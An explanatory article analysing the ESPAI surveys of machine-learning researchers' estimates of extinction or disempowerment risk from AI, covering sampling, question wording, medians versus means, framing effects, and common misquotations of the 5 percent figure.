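# Machine-learning researchers' estimates of extinction risk from AI and their support for safety research

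## The surveys and the claim they are used to support

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) covers researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when AI will reach various abilities, how good or bad the long-run result will be for humanity, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. They also say how much priority society should give to AI safety research, which AI Impacts defines as AI research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The median probability for the worst outcomes has usually been about 5 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 percent of those who answered the question about safety research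 in 2023 wanted it to have higher priority than it had.

Commentators on AI risk often cite these answers to argue that a person can give priority to the risk of extinction from AI without accepting longtermism. They point out that most machine-learning researchers are not longtermists, yet report a serious risk of extinction and want more safety research.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. For a longtermist, the main thing wrong with extinction is usually that it would prevent all later generations from existing, and those generations might include vastly more people than the roughly 8 billion alive today. Even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction could therefore outweigh large benefits to people now. Many of the best-known arguments for working on extinction risk have this form, and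 a reader who finds them unconvincing may assume that the case for worrying about AI fails too.

For someone who counts only people alive now, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everybody amounts to 80 million deaths in expectation (the probability multiplied by the roughly 8 billion people who would die). This person's conclusion depends more than a longtermist's does on how probable the catastrophe is and when it would happen. At a probability of one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which is a poor reason for putting AI ahead of ordinary public-health problems. A catastrophe in the year 2200 would kill nobody who is alive today. Plenty of people hold views somewhere in between, caring about their grandchildren's generation but giving little thought to the year 10,000.

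A survey of researchers is useful to the argument because it offers both a probability and a rough date from people who know the technology and supposedly have no longtermist agenda. Evidence that they have no such agenda must come from elsewhere, since ESPAI's questions are about AI and don't cover respondents' views on future generations.

The surveys have had a large audience. By Grace's count, the report on the 2016 wave was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017 in any field. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists citations in *The New York Times*, *The Economist*, *Vox* and *Politico*, and TIME (2024) profiled Grace after the 2023 results came out.

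### The four waves

| Wave | Where the invited authors had published | People contacted | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,600 to 1,800 (implied by the response rate) | 352 | about a fifth |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 20,066, of whom 18,459 had working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
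| 2024 | top AI venues | tens of thousands | 1,580 | about 8% or less (implied) |

For the 2016 survey, the organizers wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML. These are the two big general conferences in machine learning, a field where most research appears at conferences rather than in journals. The blog post *expert survey on ai risk* (2024) puts the response rate at roughly a fifth, which fits Grace's remark that the rate was somewhat higher in 2016 than in later surveys.

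In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences, but only half of them, because the organizers randomly split the list with another team that was preparing its own survey. For 2023 AI Impacts did not split the list and added four venues: ICLR, a third top machine-learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics; and JMLR, a journal. The organizers collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. The 15 percent response rate excludes emails that bounced. Including them would lower it to just under 14 percent.

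A change of venues could distort comparisons between waves, because researchers from the new venues might hold different opinions. Grace and colleagues checked this by separately examining the 58 percent of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that their views closely resembled those of the full sample.

Less information is publicly available about the 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" and describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues. Grace mentions in passing that tens of thousands of people had the chance to explain why they were declining the 2024 survey. If that means 20,000 or more, at most about 8 percent of those invited took part, roughly half the 2023 rate. The 2023 survey also had considerably more respondents, and for both reasons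 it is stronger evidence about the field as a whole.

A fifth survey sometimes comes up in the same discussions. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 on many of the same topics, but they reworded some questions, including the definition of human-level AI. AI Impacts therefore warns against treating much of their data as another point in the ESPAI series.

Researchers needed only one paper at a listed venue in the relevant year to be invited, so the respondents range from people near the start of their careers to people with more than 10,000 citations. All of them have first-hand experience of AI research, but few have any training in forecasting, and Grace and colleagues say explicitly that expertise in AI does not bring skill in forecasting.

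### Invitations and payment

Any survey of volunteers may have nonresponse bias, error that arises when the people who do not answer differ in opinion from those who do. Here, researchers who already worry about AI might have been more willing to take part. The organizers tried to limit this bias in the way they approached people.

They wrote to each author individually, where other surveys have let a link spread by word of mouth or relied on someone's judgment about who counts as an expert. They kept the invitation vague. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a methodological account that Grace wrote before the 2024 results appeared, the 2023 email gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. (It did link to earlier editions of the survey and give the organizers' affiliations, so a curious recipient could have learned more.)

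In 2023, before the main mailing, the organizers tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They put the email list in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. Within days the paid group had responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Respondents could take a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to one of 15 charities, and Grace estimates the total cost at around $100,000. The reasoning is that a vague invitation from a little-known project mostly attracts people with some prior interest, whereas $50 for about fifteen minutes also attracts people with none. That is plausible, but payment can only reduce the difference in motivation, and $50 may not matter to a well-paid industry researcher.

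The main invitations went out on October 15, 2023, after an advance notice. Four reminders followed before the survey closed on October 24. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk, paid for the research.

### Why most questions went to only some of the respondents

ESPAI has too many questions for one person to answer in a sitting. The 2023 survey included questions on when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and on jobs, the long-run impact of AI, eleven worrying scenarios and safety research. The organizers used software to assign questions at random, and most questions went to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents.

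Each respondent to the 2023 survey received four of the 39 tasks, which works out at about 250 estimates per task. Respondents answered all questions about dates in one of two formats, giving either a probability for a stated year or a number of years for a stated probability. Everyone received the five-outcome question, which asked respondents to spread 100 percent over five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 2,704 people answered it. Each respondent then received one of three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The three versions drew 1,321, 661 and 655 answers. About half of the respondents saw the question about the priority of safety research, which drew 1,329 answers.

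Of the 2,778 respondents, 655 answered one version of a question about extinction. AI Impacts explains that the other three-quarters were given one of two other versions, and that about 95 percent of all respondents answered one of the three. Readers have misunderstood these numbers, which may seem to show that three-quarters of the sample skipped the question.

Questions are assigned at random, so the people who answer any one of them are a fair sample of all respondents. Random assignment does not ensure that the respondents are a fair sample of the field. Asking each question of fewer people also makes the results less precise. If half of all respondents hold some opinion, the standard formula for sampling error puts the share measured from 1,321 answers within about 3 percentage points of the truth 95 times in 100. In 2022, only 149 people answered the same version of the extinction-or-disempowerment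 question, which raises the margin to about 8 points. A small shift between 2022 and 2023 on such a question could easily be noise.

Random assignment also turns the survey into an experiment on wording. When randomly assigned groups receive differently worded questions on the same subject, any gap in their answers beyond sampling noise must come from the wording. Such a gap is called a framing effect. The organizers knew from 2016 that their respondents were sensitive to framing, so they kept the alternative wordings in every later wave. Because each person sees only one version, conflicting answers from two groups do not show that any individual holds inconsistent beliefs.

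Apart from additions and small updates, the questions have stayed the same since 2016, which makes it possible to compare waves. The organizers tested new questions by asking people to take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. In 2022, researchers who had taken part in 2016 or in Zhang's survey received their old questions again instead of a new random selection, so that the organizers could follow the same people over time.

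### High-level machine intelligence

Several of the most-cited results depend on the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In ESPAI, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They are also asked to consider what is feasible, not what people have adopted, so HLMI could exist while most workers still had their jobs.

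This standard is demanding because "every task" includes surgery and house wiring as well as writing and programming. A system that beat all humans at mathematics but failed at plumbing would not qualify. Respondents to the five-outcome question are asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so their percentages are conditional on that assumption. The extinction-or-disempowerment question has no such condition and concerns "future AI advances" in general or, in one version, humans failing to control advanced AI.

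The HLMI forecasts also give a rough date for someone who counts only people alive today. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combines 1,714 respondents' forecasts into a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Most people alive today could expect to live until 2047. However, when AI Impacts asked other respondents about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the corresponding year was 2116. With that date, the argument based on people alive today looks much weaker, at least for any danger that could not arise before full automation.

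### Medians and means

Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, here 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of researchers, here 76 divided by 5, or 15.2 percent. If the highest answer were 95 percent instead of 60, the mean would rise to 22.2 percent, but the median would still be 5 percent.

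The real answers are skewed in much the same way. For the simplest version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2023, AI Impacts reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Newspapers mostly quote the median, which is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks but is less clearly the right number to act on. A policymaker who trusted every respondent equally and wanted a single probability would have good reason to use the mean, which is about three times as high. A median of 5 percent also doesn't show that researchers agree on 5 percent, since the five people in the example disagree and still have a median of 5.

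The medians for a question with several parts also need not add up to 100 percent. Each respondent to the five-outcome question gives five probabilities that add up to 100, so the five means for 2023 do too. The five medians (10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent) add up to only 75, because the median respondent can be a different person for each outcome.

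## What the 5 percent figure measures

The 5 percent figure is the median answer to three of ESPAI's four questions about catastrophe from AI, and none of the four is only about whether AI will kill everyone. The first of the four, the five-outcome question, dates from 2016. In 2022 AI Impacts added two versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question to find out what respondents had in mind when they gave a probability to an "extremely bad" outcome. It added a third version in 2023.

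### Wording of the questions

The five-outcome question begins with an instruction: "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then say "how positive or negative" they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". The options are "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

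The 5 percent is the median probability for "extremely bad", and the opening instruction makes it conditional on HLMI existing at some point. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50 percent chance of ever existing, and a 10 percent chance of turning out extremely badly if it does, should answer 10 percent, although the overall chance of a disaster from HLMI would then be only 5 percent. The question has no deadline, so a disaster in 2500 counts as much as one in 2050. Extinction is also only one example of an extremely bad impact. A respondent could have been thinking of a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a collapse that some people survive.

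The extinction-or-disempowerment question drops the assumption about HLMI. Every version opens with "What probability do you put on" and contains the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit:

- General version: the cause is "future AI advances", with no time limit.
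- Loss-of-control version: the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", with no time limit.
- 100-year version: the cause is again "future AI advances", but the catastrophe has to happen "within the next 100 years".

The general version covers any way AI could lead to catastrophe, including people deliberately using it to build a weapon that kills everybody. The loss-of-control version excludes such deliberate misuse.

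All three versions join extinction and disempowerment with "or", so a single number covers both. A researcher who gives 4 percent to extinction and 1 percent to disempowerment answers 5 percent, and so does one who reverses the two numbers. The wording does not define disempowerment, which presumably means that people survive but permanently lose any real say in what happens to them.

The median answer of 5 percent covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and nobody can tell from these questions how much of it is extinction alone. If all of it were the probability that AI kills everyone alive today, the expected toll would be 400 million deaths. Because disempowerment need not kill anyone, that number is an upper limit on the expected deaths the median answer implies. The difference doesn't matter to someone who thinks permanent disempowerment is about as bad as death.

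The 100-year version is the most relevant to someone who counts only people now living, but its time limit is still too long because few people alive in 2023 will be alive in 2123.

### Results by question and wave

The table combines results from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts. The word "implied" marks entries that follow from the median.

| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
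|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General version | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under half (implied) |
| General version | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | about half or more (implied) |
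| Loss-of-control version | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

AI Impacts argues that the finding is robust because everyone who completed the survey answered two of these questions and all four produced similar medians. That is right for the claim that the median respondent gives at least a 5 percent chance to extinction or something similar. The means varied more, ranging from 9 to 19.4 percent in 2023.

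Grace and colleagues also suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or disempowerment, because the answers to the different questions are so close. The medians fit this suggestion better than the means do. In 2023 respondents gave an average probability of 9 percent to extremely bad outcomes and 16.2 percent to extinction or disempowerment, a gap that would be surprising if they had the same events in mind both times.

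The medians may also look more alike, or more different, than the underlying answers are, because people tend to give round numbers. On the general version in 2023, the median was 5 percent and 53 percent of respondents answered less than 10 percent, so at most about 3 percent of respondents gave an answer between 5 and 10. With so few answers in that range, the median stays at 5 until about half of the group answers 10 or more, and then it jumps.

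The loss-of-control version has a median of 10 percent, twice that of the general version, although it describes a narrower event. This difference mostly reflects a small shift in the answers. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent was 47 percent on the general version and 51 percent on the loss-of-control version. If ten of the 661 people who answered the loss-of-control version had said 5 percent instead of 10, its median would have dropped below 10 percent.

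The mean estimate was 16.2 percent for the general version of the question and 14.4 percent for the 100-year version, and a gap that small could be chance. This suggests that respondents who worried about a catastrophe from AI thought most of the danger lay within the next century. That mildly supports the argument about people alive today, though the comparison doesn't distinguish a catastrophe in 2040 from one in 2115.

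### Changes from 2016 to 2023

The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and 2023.

Estimates fell considerably between 2022 and 2023, although the median stayed at 5 percent. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave it 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point drop in that share, which is more than four times the standard error (the typical size of a difference that arises from sampling alone). The median did not change because in both years fewer than half of respondents gave 10 percent or more, and 58 percent still gave at least 5 percent in 2023.

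The 2023 respondents considered extreme outcomes less likely in both directions, so they had not simply become more optimistic. The mean for extremely good outcomes fell as well, while the medians for the three moderate outcomes each rose by 5 points: from 20 to 25 percent for "on balance good", from 15 to 20 for "more or less neutral" and from 10 to 15 for "on balance bad".

There was no such decline on the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The mean for the general version went from 15.7 to 16.2 percent and the mean for the loss-of-control version from 20.5 to 19.4 percent, both changes well within sampling error. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, so a fall of perhaps 3 points could have been missed, but a fall of 5 points is unlikely to have been. Because answers to two questions about nearly the same thing changed differently, it is hard to say whether the field's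 concern about extinction fell over that year, which brought ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI.

The figures in the table describe opinion up to October 2023. The subtitle of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 wave describes advanced AI as "unsafe", which suggests that concern continued. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour such a policy because of dangers far short of extinction.

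### How far respondents disagree

In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of zero, and 48 percent gave 10 percent or more. About 27 percent gave answers in between, where the median of 5 percent lies. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that the typical researcher thinks the probability is 5 percent.

The 2023 answers were less polarized. Grace and colleagues report the shares of respondents above several thresholds, and subtracting these gives the share in each range. About 42 percent of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5 percent, and 20 percent put it at 5 percent or more but below 10. About 28 percent put it at 10 percent or more but below 25, and 10 percent put it at 25 percent or higher.

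Answers to the extinction-or-disempowerment question varied even more. On the general version, the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile answers) was 19 percentage points in both waves. People tend to give round numbers, so those two answers were probably 1 and 20 percent. If so, estimates differed by up to a factor of twenty even among the middle half of respondents.

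Prominent people disagree even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects public estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI, which range from under 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, through 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy. They were not all answering the same question, and part of the range comes from differing definitions, since some mean extinction by "doom" while others include disempowerment. The ESPAI respondents answered identical questions, so their disagreement is harder to attribute to such differences.

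Respondents can be optimistic overall and still give some probability to disaster. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents to the five-outcome question thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. Of the net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. Across the whole sample, 64 percent gave some probability to both extremes.

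More than half of the researchers who gave disaster at least a 5 percent chance expect AI to turn out well on balance. Of the 68 percent of respondents who were optimistic in this sense, 48 percent gave disaster that chance or higher, which is about 33 percent of all respondents. Among all respondents, 58 percent did so.

A researcher can be an optimist by this definition and still be very worried, for example if they give 60 percent to good outcomes, 30 percent to neutral or mildly bad ones and 10 percent to something like extinction. This combination also helps explain why people who give such answers keep building AI systems. Outside ESPAI, a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling firm, also leaned toward optimism. According to Grace and colleagues' summary, 72 percent were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17 percent were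 pessimistic.

### Region, workplace and seniority

University and industry respondents gave the same median estimate, 5 percent, both for extremely bad outcomes and for extinction or disempowerment. The medians therefore give no evidence that people with a financial stake in AI played down the danger. On the five-outcome question, industry researchers were slightly more hopeful. Their median for extremely good outcomes was 12.75 percent, compared with 10 percent in academia.

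Region made more difference, but inconsistently across questions. On the extinction-or-disempowerment question, respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, against 5 percent for those who had graduated in North America or Europe. On the five-outcome question, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in every region, and respondents from Asia were if anything the most optimistic. They gave a median of 15 percent to extremely good outcomes and 10 percent to "on balance bad" ones, while respondents from North America gave 10 percent to extremely good outcomes and 15 percent to "on balance bad" ones. The difference between 5 and 10 percent on the first question probably exaggerates the regional gap, since a few more high answers are enough to move the median from one to the other. Respondents from Asia also expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than everyone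 else, which might raise their estimate of the danger, but it should then have raised their answers to both questions.

Grace and colleagues found little difference, by most measures, between the answers of senior researchers, who might know better, and those of respondents as a whole. Among all respondents, 57.8 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. The share was 62.3 percent among those with 100 or more citations, 59 percent among those with 1,000 or more, 56.3 percent among those with 10,000 or more, and 54.7 percent among those who had started their doctorates by 2003.

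The share varied more clearly with experience, falling from 54.4 percent among researchers with at least five years in their current field to 51.4 percent among those with at least ten years and 48 percent among those with at least twenty. The median estimate in the most experienced group was therefore below 5 percent. The decline is modest, however, and that group is probably small, because half of all respondents had worked in their area for five years or less. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates. Giving extra weight to the most experienced researchers would justify a figure slightly under 5 percent, but giving it to the most cited researchers would not justify any change.

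### Other surveys

Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar five-outcome question in 2019. They wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. The median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2 percent, lower than the 5 percent figure. The medians for the other outcomes, from best to worst, were 20, 27, 16 and 10 percent.

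Zhang's survey drew its respondents from the same two conferences as the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI waves, which both produced a median of 5 percent. Concern may have dipped in 2019 and then recovered, but the survey's different wording seems at least as likely to explain the lower figure. Either way, the result shows that the field's estimate is not always 5 percent. The gap between 2 and 5 percent does not decide the argument about people alive today. Two percent of 8 billion is 160 million people, so the expected toll would be very large even if only a fraction of these outcomes were literal extinction.

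In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues instead asked language-technology researchers whether it was plausible that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". According to Grace and colleagues, 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. The 327 participants were about 5 percent of the 6,323 people the survey was meant to represent, a much lower proportion than in any ESPAI wave up to 2023.

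Nearly two thirds of these researchers did not agree that an AI disaster on that scale was plausible, but some of them may still have thought it possible, because people use "plausible" in different ways. A respondent who gave the catastrophe a 3 percent chance might well have disagreed with the statement. If most respondents took "plausible" to mean a chance of roughly 10 percent or more, the 36 percent is close to the 38 percent of ESPAI respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least that probability in 2023. The two questions still differ, since Michael's covers catastrophes that fall well short of extinction, which should have increased agreement, but only those in this century, which should have reduced it.

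*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents matters. The organizers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted form of the general version. Before the event, the median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 percent, and the mean was 50.5 percent. These results are not closely comparable with those of the 2023 survey, because the new question added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and was asked after more than two years of further AI progress. But people who choose to attend an event on existential risk from AI are also unlikely to be typical, and their answers are no guide to what machine-learning researchers think.

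### Common misquotations

The 5 percent figure is the probability that the median respondent gave to a class of outcomes that includes extinction. People often misread it as a share of researchers, as in "5 percent of AI researchers expect human extinction". The share who thought such an outcome more likely than not is a separate quantity. On the five-outcome question in 2023, it cannot have been above about a tenth, because only one respondent in ten gave a probability of 25 percent or more. The misreading makes concern seem limited to a small minority, but 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

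News coverage has introduced other errors. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by saying that leading AI scientists give a 5 percent chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. This presents a median as a shared estimate and leaves out disempowerment. It also gives the wrong number for this scenario, since the version of the question about losing control had a median answer of 10 percent.

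Academic writers also misdescribe the estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years" as 14.4 percent. That is the correct mean for the 100-year version, but it covers extinction or disempowerment, not extinction alone. A reader who multiplied it by the world's population would get more than a billion expected deaths, a figure no respondent was asked to endorse.

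The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI originally came from the loss-of-control version of the question in the 2022 survey, which had 162 respondents and a median answer of 10 percent. "Half of AI researchers" therefore meant about 81 of the 738 people who took part in the survey. The 162 were assigned to that version at random, so there is no reason to suspect they were unusually worried, but a group of that size leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. In the same survey, fewer than half of the people who saw the general version gave 10 percent or more.

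The claim was nevertheless roughly right about the 2022 respondents, even though its source was weak. Of the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. The claim fits the larger 2023 survey less well. The share was close to half on the general version (47 percent) and the loss-of-control version (51 percent), but it was 41 percent on the 100-year version and 38 percent on the five-outcome question, the only one of the four that went to everyone.

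## How wording and answer format change the estimate

In both 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's median answer was 10 percent for a catastrophe through loss of control and 5 percent for a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind. These medians are inconsistent, because one route to catastrophe cannot be more probable than all routes combined.

### A part that seems likelier than the whole

In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace noted the odd result that the median was 10 percent for the loss-of-control question but 5 percent for the general one. She suggested that this happened because different people answered each question and the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. If half of all researchers would answer 5 percent or less to either question, and the other half 10 percent or more, the median of a random group would depend on which half supplied a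 few more of its members. In a quarter of cases, chance alone would give the loss-of-control group a median of 10 percent and the general group a median of 5 percent.

Luck is a less convincing explanation when the same result appears in two consecutive waves, which on that assumption has a chance of one in sixteen. The means also differ in the same direction both times, so wording may have contributed. Respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of their own route to catastrophe, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gives them one. Psychologists have often found that people judge an event more likely when its description includes how it could happen. The gap of about 4 points in the share answering 10 percent or more in 2023 is a little under twice its standard error, too small to settle the matter. These medians are too coarse to show whether researchers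 typically answer 5 percent or 10 percent, even if wording had no effect.

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complains that many of them take an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some require respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, says the survey asks about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the AI's capabilities or a date.

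The results partly test these complaints. Of the four questions about catastrophe, only the five-outcome question assumes HLMI, and the other three produced medians at least as high. Naming a cause did not lower the estimates either, since the loss-of-control version drew the highest answers. But Dietterich also worries more broadly that asking about extinction at all makes it seem a serious possibility. Comparing these four questions cannot test that, because they all mention extinction.

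An open question would be a better test because, as the research organization Rethink Priorities points out, people who answer in their own words cannot pick a risk they had never considered before seeing it on a list. It cites a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory in which members of the public named threats to humanity unprompted. About 7 percent of American and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. People may consider a risk serious without mentioning it, so these figures measure what comes to mind, not how probable people think it is.

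### Dates for human-level AI

Wording has a much larger effect on answers to the questions about dates. In 2023, the forecast dates were 2047 for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and 2116 for full automation of labor, when all occupations are automated. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time, but the dates were about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so sampling noise is not the reason.

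The survey team does not know why forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor differ, but it points out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. The question about full automation of labor came at the end of a series, after respondents had forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably name a later date than someone who has read only the words "every task".

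The format of the answer matters too. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 50 from now), and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent). A respondent with a settled forecast would give consistent answers in either format. In 2023 the fixed-year group put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the fixed-probability group put it 17 years away. The fixed-year format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps listing 50 years in the question makes a wait that long seem ordinary.

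Each respondent supplies only three points, so Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each set of three and average the curves. Both steps require choices, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so a date like 2047 depends partly on what the analysts choose.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked researchers what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area had made since they started working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct HLMI question and 93 years from the question about occupations.

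These results show that respondents' forecasts can change a great deal with details that shouldn't matter, but they don't show that the extinction estimates are off by a similar factor. AI Impacts has tested fewer of those details for extinction. Its four extinction questions vary the cause, the time limit and the description of the outcome, but all four require a percentage as the answer, so the estimates could agree and still share an error caused by that format.

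### Percentages and odds

One experiment suggests that such an error could be very large. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran in 2022. Alongside the tournament, the team surveyed 912 college graduates, most of them from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5 percent to human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent to extinction caused by AI.

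In a follow-up survey, the team showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including the chance of a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), of being killed by lightning over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and of a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

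The estimate for AI fell from 1 in 50 (2%) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With 8 billion people alive, the first estimate implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. An argument for prioritizing AI risk that counts only people alive today holds easily at the first estimate but fails at the second.

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples that came before the answer. A person who has just read about lightning may take 1 in 300,000 as the benchmark for "very unlikely" and give a lower estimate. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change mattered more. One proposed separating the two effects by showing one group the same rare examples as percentages and another group everyday examples as odds, such as a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

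Asking for odds seems to have replaced answers that may be too high with answers that are almost certainly too low. If the chance of extinction from all causes between 2022 and 2100 were 1 in 15 million, and the rate stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over the same 78 years. Humans are more widespread and adaptable than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons, so a risk a thousand times below the mammalian average is hard to believe.

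Grace discusses the experiment in the AI Impacts FAQ and argues that somebody whose real guess is one in a million would type 0 or 1 percent, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. That would be persuasive if people had a number in mind and rounded it. But the college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was 5 percent, and people from the same sample gave a median of 1 in 15 million on a different scale. Many of them probably had no number in mind, only a feeling such as "very unlikely but not impossible". They could express that feeling as 5 percent on a scale from 0 to 100, or as 1 in 10 million on a scale that includes lightning strikes.

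Grace's argument from the high answers is stronger. If researchers who answered 5 percent meant less than 1 percent, it is unclear what the many who answered 10 or 50 percent meant. It would be strange if they all meant tiny probabilities too, and just as strange if many researchers believed the risk was above 10 percent but hardly any believed it was around 5 percent.

This problem could distort the median more than the mean. On the general version in 2023, 53 percent of respondents answered less than 10 percent, nearly all of them 5 or lower. If all of those people really meant zero, the median would fall from 5 percent to zero, but the mean would fall by less than 3 points, from 16.2 percent to something above 13, because most of it comes from people who gave high answers. A critic who thinks the true mean is negligible would have to show that the high answers are artifacts too.

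Grace also observes that if more exposure to small probabilities permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about the subject should give the lowest numbers. In ESPAI they give similar or somewhat higher ones. But worry about AI may have led them to think about the subject, which weakens this evidence.

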